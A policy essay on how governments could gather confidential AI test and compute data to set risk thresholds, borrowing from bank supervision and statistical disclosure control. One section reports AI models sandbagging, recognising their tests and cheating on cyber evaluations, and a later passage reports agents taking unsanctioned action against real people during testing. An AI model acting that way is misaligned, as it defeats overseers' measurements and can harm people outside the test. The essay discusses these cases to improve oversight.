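AI risk also lacks a common unit. The Basel Committee can total banks' shortfalls because they are all measured in euros, but a 40% score on a cyber test and a 20% score on a biology test have no meaningful sum. The simplest answer is to report each result separately, because combining them into one index would require somebody to choose and justify weights.

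Most national AI institutes also lack a supervisor's powers. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI is a research organisation within a government department. It can't order a developer to correct a bad answer. The EU AI Office can demand documents, so it could do more of the checking of answers from companies that sell in Europe.

Supervision can begin without a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that inspected members whose soundness was in doubt and could suspend or expel them. The threat had some force because banks valued their membership. An AI institute has less to withhold, but if a company refused access, the institute could at least mark that company's answers as unchecked and leave them out of the main results.

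### Models that behave differently under test

A bank can window-dress its balance sheet for a reporting date, and an AI model might change its own behaviour during a test, possibly without its developer knowing. Mehta cites research showing that advanced models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging.

It is difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was. AISI later found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A regulator can't correct for these problems by adding a fixed margin to every score, because sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating can make it look more capable.

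Testers can reduce the problem by reading records of the model's actions, removing clues that it is in a test, and comparing its results with its performance in ordinary use. They can also train it briefly on similar tasks and test it again. If its score rose from 30% to 55% (invented figures), the first score probably understated its ability, and the template should include both scores. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but a regulator would still be wise to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one that testers have checked for cheating.

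### Secrets, security and competition law

Developers have good reasons to keep some answers private. Training compute can reveal a company's strategy, and a detailed test record could show an attacker how to break into a system. The template could leave out most of this material. Mehta would exclude model weights, user data and commercially sensitive internal details from reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. A national institute could keep the exact training compute figure confidential and send the secretariat only a range, such as 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

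Companies may also reasonably worry about the testers' security. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says it still has work to do.

A government could also misuse the safety reports. Mehta warns that officials could use them to monitor companies for other purposes, force companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, or punish those that fall out of favour. Suggested protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data and ending the system on a set date unless legislators renew it. These would be worth putting in place before the first voluntary round, because a later government could inherit the data and reporting channels.

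Sharing data could also breach competition law, because rivals that exchange business information may find it easier to avoid competing. American antitrust agencies used to treat some exchanges of price and cost data in health care as normally safe if a third party collected the data, all of it was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of the figure. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so AI companies can use it as an example of sensible precautions but can't rely on it for legal protection.

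Developers would face less antitrust risk if they sent their answers only to governments, never saw one another's, and left out prices, customers and release plans. An agreement among competitors to slow down or limit their models would be much riskier than reporting past test results. This is a practical reason for governments, rather than the companies, to choose the threshold.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

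The Basel Committee includes both the Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China. An AI study would struggle to include both countries, because each government may see its companies' abilities as a military secret. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. They reply that rivals have checked each other before, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites under a 1987 agreement.

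Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, and a country that shares test results may help its rival learn which methods work. But other governments can fill in part of the template for some Chinese models without China's cooperation, because anyone can download them. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and the American CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

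Outside tests can't provide data on training compute, incidents or the share of research work, and they miss any model that a company keeps to itself. A first study would therefore probably cover the United States, Europe and a few allies, and include test results for some Chinese models. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from moving to avoid the rules. It would do less to reassure an American company worried about a Chinese competitor.

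### Why a developer would volunteer

Banks have stronger reasons to take part than AI developers do. Their supervisors press them to, and they usually know which rule the Committee is considering and roughly when it will take effect, so answering gives them a chance to change it. They have also been giving supervisors confidential data for a long time. Most AI developers have no equivalent supervisor, and no international threshold is close enough to adoption for them to influence. Ho and colleagues identified participation as one of the main difficulties for an international AI body, and voluntary data collection would have the same problem.

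A common template could still save developers work if the EU, California and New York accepted it in place of some of their separate reports. It might also help companies that want to slow down but fear losing ground. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies said progress was too fast and none of them could slow down alone. Such a company could use aggregate results to check whether its competitors faced similar risks, which is hard to judge from selective announcements.

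Volunteers would not necessarily give accurate answers. A bank may gain by making a proposed rule look expensive, but an AI developer has conflicting incentives. It may want its model to look less dangerous to regulators and more capable to investors, so it might report a low score on a biology test and a high share of automated research. Officials should check for both understatement and overstatement, and be especially careful with figures that companies also use in their marketing.

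Mehta's rule of assuming the worst when a developer withholds information would encourage fuller answers. However, it would have little force in a voluntary pilot, because a bad score has no legal consequence until a government attaches safeguards to it. The most likely first participants are the companies that already work with AISI, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They could start with training compute and the common test, then add research work once they agree on what counts as a task.

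## Turning confidential AI data into a threshold

Once developers have filled in the template, someone has to turn their answers into a threshold. Suppose a secretariat receives the training compute of eight hypothetical models and each model's result on a common test of one dangerous ability. A model that passes can do the dangerous task.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
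| Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 50 |
| Passes the test | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Missed models and false alarms

A threshold can miss a model that passes the test, or cover one that fails (a false alarm). In the table below, each threshold covers the models at or above it.

| Threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
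|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the European figure) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 (the American figure) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

On these data, a threshold of 3 is better than 1, because it catches the same five dangerous models with one fewer false alarm. Likewise, 8 is better than 10. But the table isn't enough to choose between 3 and 8. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 3 adds model C, which is dangerous, and model D, which isn't. Suppose safeguards cost €20 million per model and would prevent a disaster costing €100 billion. Covering C and D then costs €40 million, which is worth paying if model C would otherwise have more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing the disaster. The developers' submissions don't include any such probability.

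Eight models is also a very small sample. Every threshold above 2 and up to 3 covers the same six models, so a regulator could defend 2.1 as easily as 3. Only models A and B are below that range. If half of all models of their size were dangerous, there would still be a one in four chance that both failed the test.

A model can also become dangerous after its developer has reported it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A developer could fine-tune model B with 0.02 units of compute, raising its total only from 2 to 2.02, and B might then pass the test.

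*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute only as an initial filter and capability thresholds to trigger the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and *Beyond Training* also treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen. When a filter flags a model that doesn't need safeguards, the only added cost is a test. If a test costs €1 million, lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 adds €1 million for testing model B, rather than the €20 million it would add if every covered model needed safeguards. A regulator can therefore set a filter lower than a threshold that triggers safeguards directly.

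### How often to review the threshold

Suppose a developer with better training methods releases a ninth model, which took 0.8 units to train and passes the test. A threshold of 3 misses it. To cover it, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 0.8, which would cover all nine models, including the three harmless ones. Model A took the same amount of compute and failed the test, so no compute threshold can separate the two.

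Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If 3 is the right threshold today, this is where it would have to be later:

| Time from now | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 0.14 |
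| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Developers could build the ninth model after about 14 months at the slower rate, or about four months at the faster one. If an AI study took nine months to publish, as the Basel Committee's monitoring does, its threshold would be between 2 and 22 times too high when it was published.

A regulator can allow for some of this in advance. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and reviews are t years apart, the threshold stays low enough until the next review if the regulator sets it at:

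threshold from the data / gᵗ

With reviews every six months and a 3-fold annual fall, this gives about 1.7. With a 60-fold fall it gives 0.39, which covers every model in the example. If efficiency improves that fast, a compute threshold soon stops distinguishing dangerous models from others, however often regulators review it. Ansari quotes Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

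Reviewing the threshold every six months seems a reasonable start, with an extra review whenever a model below it passes the test. Mehta proposes updating the reporting form at least once a year, with a faster route for emergencies. Yearly updates may be enough for a form but would be too slow for the threshold.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt very large training runs. It suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit, using a broad set of tests to detect when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. It also suggests a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. But governments will miss the ninth model if they test only models above the threshold, so they also need to test a sample of smaller ones, especially from developers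 that report new training methods.

Lowering a threshold adds work for regulators. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 77 above 10²⁵. A threshold that moves with the largest model would limit the work, but it would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would start at 5 units in the example, already too high to cover model C. Once someone trained a model with 500 units, the threshold would rise to 50 and would not cover a new model like G.

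### How much risk to accept

Data can show which models a threshold would cover, but how much risk to tolerate is a political choice. Other industries make that choice explicitly by limiting the likelihood of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues report that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

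For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing such a risk threshold and then working out which capabilities would exceed it. Suppose a government accepts an extra risk of at most 1 in 1,000 a year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. It estimates that ten groups try each year, and that a group that completes the laboratory work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the remaining steps. If a model raises the chance of completing the laboratory work by x, the extra yearly risk is about:

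10 × x × 1/1,000 = x/100

This reaches the limit when x is 10 percentage points. The hypothetical model that raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 10% to 25% would exceed it. If the government accepted a risk of 2 in 1,000 instead, the limit would rise to 20 points and the model would be acceptable. The limit depends just as much on the estimates. If the remaining steps succeed one time in 200, the original risk threshold allows an increase of only 2 points.

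Because nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. A regulator would have to weigh possible harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

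So far, developers have made most of these choices. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them signed safety commitments, while 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but could choose how to define them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework did not define "severe harm".

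Many developers also consider only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, and they choose different baselines. The model in the laboratory example adds 15 percentage points compared with having no AI model, but only 5 compared with a competitor's model that already gets novices to 20%, which puts it under the limit of 10. A series of models that each added 5 points over the previous one could take novices from 10% to 50% without any of them crossing the limit.

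Proposals for international limits differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. These amounts range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the strictest limit would have prohibited every model in the example and the loosest none. The proposals may reflect different views about when models become dangerous, about how much danger to accept, or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the amounts alone.

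Governments could make their choice clearer by announcing, before they see the data, how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed model. Otherwise, a government that learns one of its own companies is just above a proposed threshold may find reasons to raise it. The Basel Committee assumed a milder run on deposits after seeing how many banks would fail the first version of its rule.

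### How a total can expose one developer

The public needs to see some of the evidence to judge the threshold, but AI has so few large developers that even a total can reveal a developer's confidential data. Suppose five developers report compute of 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, and the secretariat publishes only the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 30 and conclude that the largest has at most 70, a poor estimate because it is 40% too high. If only three developers report, with 60, 35 and 5, the same subtraction gives 65, which is only 8% too high.

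Statistical offices face this problem whenever a few companies dominate an industry. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, advise them to set a maximum tolerable risk of disclosure and then publish data that are as useful as possible within it. The handbook's chapter on totals, *Magnitude tabular data*, recommends the "p% rule", under which a total is unsafe to publish if:

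total – largest – second-largest < p% of largest

With p at 10, the first total is safe because subtracting the two largest figures leaves 20, which is more than 10% of the largest figure (5). The second is unsafe because the subtraction leaves only 5, which is less than 10% of the largest figure (6). Official British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), gives a typical range for p of 5 to 25. Under this guidance, statisticians should keep the exact value secret, since knowing it would help someone work out a company's figure.

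A minimum number of contributors isn't enough to keep each company's figure confidential. Five developers with 60, 35, 2, 2 and 1 units would satisfy the Federal Reserve's minimum of four, but the second-largest could still estimate the largest's figure to within about 8% by subtracting its own from the total. The secretariat must also combine the figures for each company's models before applying the rule. The eight models in the example took 110.8 units in total. If one company trained G and H, and another trained D, E and F, the second could estimate the first's 80 units at 85.8, only 7% too high.

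Outside estimates make disclosure easier still. In the example with five developers, suppose the second-largest uses public information to estimate that the three smallest have between 16 and 24 in total. It can then work out that the largest has between 46 and 54, which is within 8% of the true figure. This is a realistic worry for AI because Epoch AI already publishes compute estimates for many models.

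The threshold itself can reveal confidential data. If everyone knows that the secretariat sets it at the size of the smallest dangerous model, they can infer from a threshold of 3 that a model of exactly that size passed the test. Rounding the threshold down to 2 would hide this but add one false alarm.

### Ways to protect the figures

| Remedy | How it would work here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
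| Ranges | Publish compute only as 1–10 or 10–100 | Two of the four models in the lower range pass, so readers can't compare thresholds of 3 and 8 |
| Delay | Publish exact figures a year later | By then the right threshold may be 3 to 60 times lower |
| Suppression | Leave out unsafe totals | Other figures have to go too, as in the Federal Reserve's release |
| Pass-or-fail counts | Publish that five of eight models passed | A count can reveal individual results when there are few developers |
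| Confidential briefings | Show everything to selected officials | The public has to trust them |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Compute the total without showing anyone the separate figures | The total itself may still be unsafe |

Pass-or-fail counts are the most useful of these, because they are enough to build a table of missed models and false alarms. But they can still reveal individual results. If three developers each submit one model and two pass, the developer whose model failed knows that both competitors passed. If a developer joins for the next round and the number of passes rises from five to six while the other models stay the same, everyone can work out that the newcomer's model passed.

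Suppression would remove a lot of information. According to the British guidance, hiding one unsafe figure can require hiding up to three others. With so few developers, there might be little left to publish.

Privacy-preserving computation lets developers work out the total without showing their figures to the secretariat or each other. In a simple version, each developer splits its figure into random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The developer with 60 might use 25, 45 and –10. Each developer then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the result, and the three results add up to 100. But the developer with 35 can still subtract its own figure from 100 and learn that the other two total 65. Nobody can question an odd figure because nobody sees the individual figures, so this method is best for figures that an auditor has already checked.

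The simplest remedy may be to ask for permission to publish. If the developer with 60 agrees in writing, the secretariat has to protect only the other two developers' figures. The largest developer could estimate the second-largest developer's figure at 40, which is 14% above the true 35, so the total passes a 10% rule. Many AI developers already publish some test results and might agree, but they should be free to refuse. According to the handbook's chapter, a company that thinks others can work out its figures may stop answering, or give inaccurate answers if it has to reply.

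### Who could check the result

If AI institutes copied the Basel Committee's secrecy, outsiders would be unlikely to find an error like the one the Committee corrected in November 2025. The calculation for eight models is easy to repeat, so mistakes are more likely to be in the data, for example if an institute stopped a test too early or a developer left out part of its training compute.

National statistical offices offer a better model. Britain's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers work with detailed data in a secure setting, and its staff check the results before releasing them. An AI institute could let a few researchers with no ties to the developers repeat the calculation, try other thresholds and read the test records. The institute's staff should be able to remove confidential figures from what the researchers write, but not criticism. This would also help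 with complaints like the one American banks made in 2023.

Another country's institute could rerun the test on some of the models. Someone outside the companies should also check which models the threshold covers. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warn that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

Mehta proposes publishing each developer's own risk score beside a score calculated by a standard method, so that readers can see any gap. That would be valuable, but it would require naming developers or publishing figures that others could trace to them. A pilot could start by publishing only the number of developers whose own results disagreed with the institute's. Mehta also proposes an oversight board, with members from AI companies and civil society, that could see whether officials were using the data for other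 purposes.

### What a small pilot should publish

A pilot could cover one test and about eight models from four or five developers, without setting a binding threshold. It should report within about three months of the tests, since the right threshold may fall quickly, and publish:

- the template, the test conditions, and how many developers the institutes invited and how many took part
- the number of missed models and false alarms at several possible thresholds
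- how often two institutes disagreed about whether the same model had passed
- how many answers the institutes corrected, and how the corrections changed the results
- how much risk the governments were willing to accept, and who decided

If some of these figures would expose a developer, the institutes should say which ones they left out and let the accredited researchers see them.

Agreement between institutes deserves the most attention, because with so few models one mistake can change the choice of threshold. If model C passed only because of an error in the test, a threshold of 8 would flag every dangerous model and no others. Two institutes could sensibly aim to agree on at least seven of the eight models and retest any on which they disagree.

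The pilot should also meet some practical tests. No outsider should be able to work out a confidential figure from the published results, and the institutes could ask an independent team to try. Most of the developers should be willing to take part again. Mehta suggests exercises to measure how quickly people respond to a warning, and a pilot could similarly record the time from a dangerous test result to a new safeguard.

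A pilot could meet all these standards without finding a good threshold, so governments shouldn't judge it by whether it produced a number. If the ninth model appeared during the pilot, the institutes should report that compute alone could not identify the dangerous models.
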